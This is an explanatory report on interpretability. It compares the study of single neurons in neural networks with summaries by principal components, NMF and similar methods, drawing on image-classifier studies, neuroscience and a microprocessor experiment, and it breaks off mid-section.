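# Summarising a neural network's activity in higher-level components, and how this compares with studying single neurons

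## Neurons, layers and what it means to summarise them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for combining these numbers, adjusting the rules over many examples until the outputs are good. The people who run the procedure cannot simply look up how the finished network works, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out.

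Researchers can study a network one neuron at a time, or they can combine many neurons into a smaller or simpler set of components and study those. A large network has far too many neurons to inspect by hand, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. But researchers construct the components themselves, and a component may describe the network's activity well without matching anything the network uses. This raises the question of when a summary explains how a network works and when it only fits the data.

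### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer has three neurons, which output 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is (0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and it outputs zero.

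A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list called the activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A set of axes for describing such points is a basis, and the set made up of the individual neurons' axes is the neuron basis. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its strength on an input is a single number, as a neuron's activation is.

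A convolutional network, the classic design for images, runs the same detector at every position of the picture, so each detector (or channel) produces a map instead of one number. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call one position in the map a neuron, while others use the word for the whole channel. In this report, "neuron" means the whole channel.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out its parts. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and then multiplies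 by a second matrix, the down projection, to return to the original size. The neurons are the hidden units in the middle, after the nonlinear function and before the down projection. Attention and MLP both add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. If r is the stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then layer i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

### Why the neuron axes are special

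One could describe an activation vector along any axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the neuron axes deserve attention in some places and not in others. If the rest of the network only ever multiplies a vector by weights, one can apply an invertible linear transformation M to the vector and the inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that come next without changing the network's outputs. The vector's coordinates change but the network's behaviour does not, so that behaviour gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates over the new ones.

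An elementwise nonlinearity, a function such as ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately, removes this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back yields (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network's behaviour therefore depends on which axes the function acts along. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its axes special, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. The hidden units of an MLP qualify, but the residual stream and the MLP's output after the down projection do not. This matters for later comparisons because, as Arora and colleagues point out, earlier work had used the MLP's output as the stand-in for neurons.

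The theory does not hold perfectly in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a transformer with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They then changed the one normalisation step that depends on the axes and rotated all the weights at random. The model's error barely changed, so the finished model did not need those axes. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales updates separately for each coordinate. An axis can therefore look special because of how the network was trained, even if the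 network does not need it.

A privileged basis makes a neuron more likely to represent one recognisable property, but does not guarantee it. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

### Four ways to summarise a layer

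The oldest approach describes a network's activity with fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Its standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) sets out the steps for brain recordings, and the arithmetic is the same for artificial networks. PCA first computes the covariance of each pair of neurons i and j, which is the average over all inputs of (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) × (rⱼ − mean of rⱼ), where r is a neuron's activation. These covariances form a square matrix C, which is factored as C = QΛQᵀ. The columns of Q are new axes at right angles to one another, and the diagonal entries of Λ give the variance along each. PCA keeps the first few axes, those with the most variance, and drops the rest. In an illustration from *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021), the first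 component of three neurons' activity accounts for 73% of the variability, and the first two together account for 93%.

A researcher can also sort neurons into groups that tend to act together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) does this for GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose layers each produce tens of thousands of activations per picture. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which resembles PCA but forbids negative weights. The article says that any grouping loses some information in exchange for a summary small enough for a person to take in, and that the right grouping depends on its purpose. Groups that best reproduce the activations show what the network detected. To show what caused the output, the groups should instead be fitted to the attributions, which are estimates of how much each unit contributed to that output. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic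 Interpretability* (2025), such methods are no longer the predominant way to decompose language models.

The methods that largely replaced them use more components than there are neurons, rather than fewer. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of features, but only a few are active on any one input, so each input has a shorter description despite the longer list of components.

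The most compressed summary of a network's activity is a single direction or a plain sentence. In many systems that represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction. A sentence is easier to read than a direction but loses detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several neurons that could all be labelled "floppy ear", but they appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ear.

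### Four neurons, two components

A small invented example shows what fitting the data can and cannot establish. Suppose two components drive all the activity in a layer of four neurons. Component A has the weights (2, 1, 0, 1), so at strength 1 it raises neuron 1's activity by 2 and that of neurons 2 and 4 by 1 each, and leaves neuron 3 unchanged. Component B has the weights (0, 1, 1, 2). Five inputs contain A and B in different strengths.

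| Input | Strength of A | Strength of B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Two numbers per input now replace four without losing any information. A researcher who saw only the four right-hand columns might well find A and B and conclude that the layer "really" tracks these two things.

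But a different pair also fits every row of the table exactly: C = A + B, with weights (2, 2, 1, 3), and D = A − B, with weights (2, 0, −1, −1). For example, input 5 contains C with strength 2 and D with strength −1, and 2 × (2, 2, 1, 3) − (2, 0, −1, −1) = (2, 4, 3, 7). In general, if X is the table of activations, S the table of strengths and P the table of weights, then X = SP, and X = (SM)(M⁻¹P) for any invertible M. This is the same cancellation that made the residual stream's axes arbitrary, and it gives infinitely many pairs with a perfect fit.

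PCA returns yet another pair of directions. The first has weights of about (0.20, 0.45, 0.35, 0.80) and accounts for 81% of the variance. The second has weights of about (0.92, 0.14, −0.32, −0.17) and accounts for the other 19%. PCA gives a definite answer only because it requires axes at right angles and ranks them by variance. A and B are not at right angles, so PCA could never return them both, whatever the data.

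If we also assume that no weight or strength can be negative, A and B are the only pair left, apart from rescaling, because neuron 1 is silent when only B is present and neuron 3 is silent when only A is. This assumption would be appropriate if the network works by adding up non-negative parts, but the data do not establish that it does. Elhage and colleagues, in the paper on superposition, have the same difficulty defining a feature. To them, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures, but they find no definition they are confident about.

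### Four tests of a summary

Reconstruction, the test used in the example above, means rebuilding the activation vectors from the components and measuring the error, often as the share of variance recovered. A summary that reconstructs the activations badly has left something out. Good reconstruction is less informative, because different sets of components can achieve it equally well. In the example, A and B, C and D, and the two principal components all score 100%.

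Intervention means changing a component and measuring the effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(neuron 2 − ½ × neuron 1 − 1). On input 5 it outputs 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Subtracting component A from the layer leaves the output at 2, while subtracting B reduces it to 0, because this neuron responds only to B. This is harder to see with components C and D, since removing C reduces the output to 0 and removing D reduces it to 1, so both seem to matter. Single neurons mislead here in a different way. Neuron 3 always equals the strength of B, but setting it to zero has no effect on the output because the next layer gives it no weight.

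Setting a neuron or component to zero or to its average is called ablation. Feucht and Bau found that ablating one neuron that responds to snow in a scene-classifying network lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Ablation can create activations that the network could never produce, and its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In the earlier example, removing C from input 5 leaves neuron 1 at −2, which no ReLU neuron can output. Researchers therefore often substitute the neuron's average over many inputs, or its activation from a matched input. For example, they might use "The parent" in place of "The parents" to study whether the model continues with "is" or "are".

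Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, turn this into a score for circuits, small sets of units that supposedly carry out one behaviour. They keep the circuit, replace everything outside it with averages, and measure some quantity m, for instance how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

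If the full model's preference is 4, the fully ablated model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 0.75. To measure a companion score, completeness, researchers ablate the circuit itself and check that the preference disappears. This can reveal a second set of units doing the same job.

The third test is human recognition. People look at the inputs on which a neuron or component is most active and judge whether these have something in common, or whether a proposed label fits. A summary that fails this test is hard to use, but passing gives no evidence about causes. Neuron 3 in the example would pass easily if B were something familiar, such as wheels.

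The last test is how the summaries handle a new kind of input. A sixth input might give neuron 2 an activation of 3 and every other neuron an activation of 0. No mixture of A and B produces this pattern. The closest mixture gives neuron 2 an activation of 0.67, and with these rebuilt activations the neuron in the next layer outputs 0 instead of 2. The other two pairs fail in the same way because they can only describe patterns in the same plane. Real summaries can be even narrower. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* fits its groups to one image at a time and warns against reusing them on another.

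### The same dispute in neuroscience

Brain researchers have argued about single cells and populations for much longer. The neuron doctrine holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Yuste (2015) traces it to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and the physiologist Charles Sherrington. He ties its success to the instruments of the time, first a stain that made single cells visible and then electrodes that recorded from one cell at a time. With these electrodes, researchers found cells in the frog's retina that seemed specialised for detecting flies, and later cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys and humans that responded to particular faces. In 1972, Barlow extended the doctrine to perception in *Single Units and Sensation*. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing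 an event about as complex as one described by a single word.

Yuste doubts that the face cells support this. An electrode samples a handful of cells out of hundreds of thousands or millions, so it is very unlikely to find the only cell that responds to a certain person's face. More likely, a large population responds to that face and the electrode hit one of its members. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes a separate objection, that a cell that fires at edges represents edges only if other parts of the brain use its firing. They might instead use the pattern across many cells, or the timing of the spikes. A recording alone cannot show which of these they use, because a neuron can follow something perfectly and have no effect, as neuron 3 could with B.

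Ebitz and Hayden describe the rival view, the population doctrine, as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They take this formulation from Saxena and Cunningham's *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), but the idea goes back at least to Donald Hebb's cell assemblies in the 1940s. Researchers who hold this view treat the joint activity of all recorded cells as a point in a space with one axis per cell, and look for the directions in which that point moves as the task changes. This has led to findings that few would have looked for by studying one cell at a time. In one visual area of the cortex, the direction of the activity vector indicates which object an animal is seeing, while its length, roughly the total activity of all cells whatever their preferences, predicts how well the animal will remember the object later.

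Neuroscientists moved towards studying populations partly because of cells with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of several variables and are the brain's counterpart of polysemantic neurons. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe an experiment in which rats judged the rate of flashes or clicks. Few cells in the parietal cortex responded purely to the choice or purely to the type of stimulus, but a simple linear classifier could easily decode the task from the cells' combined activity. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a cell that seems to respond to only one variable may be a mixed cell that nobody has tested on enough tasks.

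Few of these writers want to stop studying single cells. Ebitz and Hayden sympathise with the population doctrine but hold that a new level of analysis need not replace the old one. Bayones and colleagues call the two descriptions complementary, and caution that population activity may separate neatly into one direction for the stimulus and another for the decision even when the individual cells form a continuum, with no distinct class for either.

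## Image classifiers: principal components and neuron groups against single neurons

Researchers can record every neuron of an image classifier on as many pictures as they like, which nobody can do in a brain. They can also show people the pictures that activate a neuron or a component most strongly, and ask whether these have anything in common. Two studies used these methods to compare components with neurons directly. One tested principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the other tested components found by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) in two later classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The components did better in both studies, but part of their advantage came from how the researchers set up the comparisons.

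### Three ways to compress a layer

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and NMF all approximate a table of activations by multiplying a table of strengths by a table of weights, as in the earlier example with four neurons. They constrain the two tables differently, so they find different components in the same data.

For a given number of components, PCA rebuilds the activations with the smallest squared error of any linear method. Its components are at right angles to each other but can have negative weights, so one can cancel part of another. In the four-neuron example, two components, A and B, generated the data, and each PCA component mixes them. The first is 0.10 × A + 0.35 × B and the second is 0.46 × A − 0.32 × B.

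ICA does not require its components to be at right angles. It looks for components whose strengths are statistically independent, meaning that the strength of one gives no information about the strength of another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. The strengths of A and B in the example are uncorrelated, but so are those of the two principal components and of infinitely many other pairs, so zero correlation is not enough to identify A and B. ICA therefore also uses the shape of the distributions. A mixture of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so ICA searches for the directions whose strengths look least like a bell curve. This requires far more than five inputs, and it fails if the original strengths also follow bell curves. The assumption of independence may also be wrong, since wheels and windows, for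 example, tend to appear in the same pictures.

NMF minimises the squared error, as PCA does, but allows no negative numbers. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use it to find what they call concepts in image classifiers. In the notation of the earlier example, where X is the table of activations, S the strengths and P the weights, NMF solves

minimise ‖X − SP‖², with every entry of S and P at least zero.

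The constraint suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. It also tends to produce sparse components, so that each component involves fewer neurons and each picture fewer components. This is because if a component raises a neuron that should be silent, no other component can subtract the excess, so the best fit usually sets many weights and strengths to zero. However, NMF has a larger error than PCA, and finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general. Programs instead improve S and P in turn until neither gets better, which guarantees only a local optimum. Fel and colleagues also note that the solution is generally not unique.

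### Neuron groups and activation atlases

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made early use of NMF to group neurons in an image classifier. The article acknowledges that NMF represents activations less efficiently than factorisation without the non-negativity constraint, but uses it because the resulting groups seemed more independent and more meaningful. This impression came from looking at pictures and was not tested by experiment.

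Those groups described one image at a time. A year later, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presented a way to survey a whole layer of the same classifier, also called InceptionV1. The method takes the activation vector at one random position in each of a million random training images. UMAP, a technique that keeps similar points close together, lays these vectors out on a flat map. The method then divides the map into a grid and averages the vectors in each cell. Finally, an optimisation procedure generates a picture for each cell that would produce roughly its average activation. In a middle layer, the resulting chart has animal heads in one corner, fur and legs below them, and beaches and lakes further down.

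The article compares neurons to letters and common combinations of neurons to words, because one learns more about English from its words than from its alphabet. The atlas can also expose associations that affect the output. For instance, it helps explain how a picture of a baseball can make the network label a grey whale as a great white shark. But the atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled images. A path across it from a single fruit to many is smooth in the flattened layout but may not be smooth in the original space.

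### A filter bank with known properties

Nobody knows what the right components of a trained network are, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer to get around this problem. It contained 28 Gabor filters, which are small detectors for striped patterns. Similar filters appear in the early layers of trained image classifiers and in the human visual system. The filters differed only in frequency (how closely packed the stripes are), angle, and phase (where the dark and light stripes fall).

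Dey and colleagues applied PCA, ICA and NMF to the layer's activations, first with three components and then with six. For each component, they generated a row of pictures from its lowest strength to its highest and looked for what changed along the row. ICA recovered all three properties. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, possibly because its components have to be at right angles to each other. NMF recovered none, and its pictures showed no meaningful change along any component. Dey and colleagues suggest that this could be because NMF doesn't allow negative numbers. That would make sense for a property such as phase, where the two ends of the scale are opposites, because a component that starts at zero can represent only one of them.

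They then studied the first two layers of InceptionV1. Other researchers had already sorted the neurons in these layers by hand, which gave a list of seven properties to look for: the same three stripe properties and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the green–red contrast in both layers and stripe frequency in the first.

The filter bank is the better test because its properties were known by construction. The InceptionV1 list came from studying single neurons, so the components only recovered what that work had already found. In both tests the researchers interpreted the pictures themselves while knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn about confirmation bias. They also kept to early layers, where it is fairly clear what to expect.

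### AlexNet: 42 components or 2,782 neurons

A simpler way of making the pictures then let the group study every layer of AlexNet (Dey, 2021, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*). The resulting paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), argues that neurons are a poor basis for explaining networks like AlexNet because these networks spread their representations over many neurons. It compares the highest-variance principal components with the highest-variance neurons in three ways.

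The simplest way to compare principal components with single neurons is to count how many of each it takes to account for a given share of the variance in a layer's activity. In fc1, the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, whereas 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons are needed to reach the same share.

The components were certain to do better in this comparison because PCA selects the directions with the most variance. In any layer of any network, the first k components account for at least as much variance as the best k neurons. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it mainly reflects how strongly the neurons are correlated.

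The count also understates how much single neurons capture, because it includes only each neuron's own variance. In the four-neuron example, neurons 4 and 1 vary most, with 52% and 20% of the total variance, so two neurons account for 72% by this count and two principal components for 100%. But neuron 2 always equals ½ × neuron 4 + ¼ × neuron 1, and neuron 3 always equals ½ × neuron 4 − ¼ × neuron 1. The other two neurons can therefore be calculated exactly from neurons 1 and 4, which means neurons 1 and 4 carry as much information as the two components.

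In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked random neurons from the last layer before the output in several image classifiers, then trained a linear classifier for a new task using only those neurons. With 20% of ResNet50's 2,048 neurons, accuracy on CIFAR10, a task with ten kinds of object, came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. Once k was large enough, k random neurons did about as well as the first k principal components. The number of neurons one can remove depends on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, one could remove 90% of ResNet50's neurons on CIFAR10, but only 20% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. Principal components therefore give a much shorter summary when a few dozen items are enough, but they contain no information that the neurons lack.

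Variance is a doubtful guide to importance. Dey and colleagues recorded activations before the nonlinear function, which in AlexNet is a ReLU, so the variance they measured among negative values never reaches the next layer. Ranking by variance can also put relevant dimensions far down the list, although the evidence for this comes from brains. Han and Bonner (2026), in *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, applied PCA to brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They showed 80 other people two clusters of images, one of which came from an extreme of a component, and asked which cluster was more similar to a reference image. Components 10 to 100 were as relevant to these judgements as components 1 to 10, although the later ones had no obvious meaning and accounted for much less variance.

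### Removing components and ordering pictures

Dey and colleagues next compared components and neurons by ablation. They removed a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the one with the most variance, and tracked how AlexNet's accuracy fell. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components than when they removed neurons.

This shows that the leading components matter to what AlexNet does. It is weaker evidence that they are better units than neurons, since removing a component usually changes the activations more than removing a neuron does. Removing the first 42 components of fc1 removes 80% of the variance. The 42 neurons with the most variance can hold at most 38%, given that it takes 2,782 neurons to reach 80%, and they probably hold far less. A larger change to the activations should do more damage, whatever the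 directions mean. Removing neurons also does less damage if the remaining ones carry much the same information. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance in both conditions.

The last comparison involved 22 participants. For each component or neuron, Dey and colleagues chose points along its axis and found the image patches whose activations came closest to each point. Participants saw these patches in two rows, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to choose the row that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was higher for components than for neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

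Shuffling is a sensible control, because a person who cannot tell the true order from a random one has not understood the scale. But participants did not have to say what was changing, so they could have recognised a component's true order just because its patches went smoothly from dark to light. High variance may also have made the order easier to see, because a high-variance component usually covers a longer stretch of activation space than a single neuron, so the patches at its two ends may differ more.

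An older experiment on the same network favoured neurons, but it compared them with random directions rather than principal components. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts how many different visual concepts match an individual neuron in AlexNet's layer conv5. After a random rotation of the axes, the number of concepts that matched an axis was 80% lower. A rotation loses no information, so the neuron axes must line up with recognisable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. This does not contradict the study of principal components, because principal components are not arbitrary directions.

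*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) bases its argument for principal components on training. Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50 models and tracked when each principal component of the finished network emerged. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training images, while others kept changing until near the end. Individual neurons showed no such division into early and late. Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components are the natural basis for understanding what the network learns. The components do show an order that is not visible in single neurons, but each neuron's activity mixes many components, some early and some late, so one would expect the order to blur in the neuron basis and in most other bases too. The order also doesn't show whether later layers use the information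 in those components.

### NMF components and neurons in front of 481 participants

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used components from CRAFT, the NMF method of Fel and colleagues. In its original form, CRAFT collects the images that a network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. It then records the activations for each crop and factorises them. If a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that component is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, splitting the component into parts. Fel and colleagues tested the splitting by showing people five crops from the same class, four of which shared a component. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time for the original components and 75% for the parts, a difference that could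 be due to chance. People without a technical background found it 61% of the time for the original components and 67% for the parts, a statistically significant improvement.

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 met the inclusion criteria. Each participant was tested on either neurons or components and completed 40 trials. In each trial, nine images on the right strongly activated the neuron or component and nine on the left did not. The participant saw two more images in the middle and had to choose the one that belonged with the group on the right. This should be easier when the images on the right share a clearer visual pattern. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

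People can sometimes solve such a trial without seeing the pattern. If the images on the left are all of monkeys, they only need to work out that the answer is not the monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated their first experiment, on ResNet50, with a control. They chose images on the left that showed the same kinds of object as those on the right, using broader categories when they could not find an exact match. They then ran the controlled version on VGG16.

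| Network | Control for kind of object | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with NMF components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did better with components than with neurons in all three comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. With the control, the gap for ResNet50 almost doubled, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so guessing from the kind of object does not explain the advantage. Colin and colleagues reviewed the trials and judged that the control worked only partly. With neurons, participants still chose the right image about three times out of four.

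Components from deeper layers were easier to recognise. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of components grows with depth. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one need not differ significantly. With about 80 neurons or components per condition, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG16 is roughly one standard error, assuming the two correlations are independent.

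### Which network is easier to understand?

The ranking of the two networks also depended on whether neurons or components were tested. With neurons, VGG16 scored slightly higher than ResNet50, 77.1% to 76.2%, a difference well within chance. An earlier automated comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues had also put VGG16 ahead. With components, ResNet50 led by 85.1% to 81.5%. Colin and colleagues give a p-value of 0.016 for this lead, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. ResNet50's lead is therefore statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

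Colin and colleagues explain the reversal by superposition, in which features outnumber neurons. If ResNet50 relies on it more, its neurons would mix more patterns, and judging it by single neurons would make it look worse than it is. To test this they measured how closely each component aligns with a single neuron. For a component with weights d over p neurons, the score is

(√p − sum of d / √(sum of d²)) / (√p − 1).

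A component that consists of one neuron scores 1, and a component spread evenly over all neurons scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's components are spread over more neurons.

This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because neurons can share a component without superposition. In the four-neuron example, component A has the weights (2, 1, 0, 1) and scores (2 − 4/2.45) / (2 − 1) = 0.37. Component B has the same score. Both are spread over several neurons, yet the layer has fewer components (two) than neurons (four), which is the opposite of superposition. The published paper's abstract appropriately describes ResNet50's representations as only "potentially more superposed".

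### How the NMF components were chosen

The most serious limit on the comparison is that Colin and colleagues fitted components separately for each neuron, rather than summarising a whole layer and then testing the summary. For each of the 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, recorded the whole layer's activations on those images, and fitted ten NMF components. They kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

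If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and 200 of its 300 top images show cats, this procedure would probably select a component for cats and leave out the cars. Participants would find the component easier to recognise than the neuron, but it would describe only part of what the neuron does. Colin and colleagues chose the procedure to give each neuron a matching component. It supports their claim that a neuron's mixed responses can contain a cleaner pattern, but it does not show that a list of such components would account for the layer's activity.

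The images used to illustrate a component also came only from the 2,500 images that activated the neuron most and the 400 that activated it least. A component that looks like a cat detector in this pool might respond just as strongly to something else in the tens of thousands of validation images outside it. Colin and colleagues say future work should test components fitted to the activations of full layers.

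The difference between the tasks helps reconcile NMF's failure on the filter bank with these results. The filter bank required a scale along which a property such as angle varies. Participants in the later study only had to recognise something present in one group of images and absent from another, which suits components that can only add to each other.

### From recognising a pattern to predicting the network

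A person may recognise what a component responds to without knowing whether the network uses it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt warn that methods built on intuition risk illusory progress, citing work on single neurons as one example. Colin and colleagues guarded against this by estimating how sensitive the output was to each neuron and component, multiplying the strength of each by the gradient of the output. Components and neurons mattered about equally in ResNet50, and components mattered slightly more in VGG16. This makes it unlikely that the components were easy to recognise but irrelevant. But the estimate measures only the size of a component's effect, not which later neurons respond to it or how they combine it with other components.

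Fel and colleagues avoided gradients here because they are often noisy. CRAFT instead multiplies the strength of every component by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times, then computes for each component the share of the variation in the output that remains when the other components stay fixed. This share, the total Sobol index, includes the effects a component has only in combination with others. When the researchers removed components in order of this index, the network's score for the class fell faster than with a gradient-based ranking. Because NMF uses no negative numbers, weakening a component never gives a neuron a negative activation, which a ReLU could not produce. But the test starts from the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't measure the effect of anything the NMF failed to capture.

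In a harder task than recognising a pattern, participants studied images and the network's decisions, some with an explanation of each decision, and then predicted its decisions on new images without help. In one scenario, the network distinguished huskies from wolves and had a hidden bias. People who had seen no explanations predicted 56 to 66% of its decisions correctly, depending on the session, and people who had seen CRAFT's components predicted 91 to 97%. When the network sorted leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, the figures were 70 to 79% without explanations and 86 to 87% with CRAFT's components.

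The remaining scenario involved complex mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. People did worse with CRAFT (49 to 57%) than with no explanation (59 to 62%). None of the other methods tested beat that baseline either. Those methods were heatmaps and an older technique for finding concepts, so the experiment did not compare components with single neurons.

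## A microprocessor and small transformers: summaries checked against known workings

Dey and colleagues used the filter bank in the previous section to check their components against properties they had built in. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already applied neuroscience methods, including NMF, to a computer chip that engineers understand completely. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules, simplified them, and compared the simplified versions with the originals on new kinds of input. In both studies, summaries that fitted the data well were uninformative or misleading about how the system worked.

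### A chip running three games

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's early game console used a nearly identical chip. A group called Visual6502 photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and wrote a simulator that reproduces the state of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the games as behaviours and the transistors as neurons. The chip only started the games up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no game controls.

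They knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, one instruction may make the chip add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold eight bits each. They judged each analysis by whether it brought them closer to this description.

### One transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording first forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games, and for 1,565 it stopped none. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

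The 186 transistors are parts of simple devices, such as adders, that programs of all kinds use. None is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some were. A game may fail without one of them because of the particular instructions it runs while starting up, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. They think the experiment would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran.

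Jonas and Kording next counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip output a pixel, and plotted this rate against the pixel's brightness. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

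The tuning curves are only correlations, so they cannot show what a transistor does. Forcing a transistor on does establish a cause, but Jonas and Kording measured whether a game starts, and that effect is too far removed from the transistor's function to reveal it.

### Six components for 3,510 transistors

Summaries of many transistors were not much better. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in five regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. This method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

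They then applied NMF to the activity of all the transistors over 100,000 time steps and compared the resulting components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, another followed a second clock signal in opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

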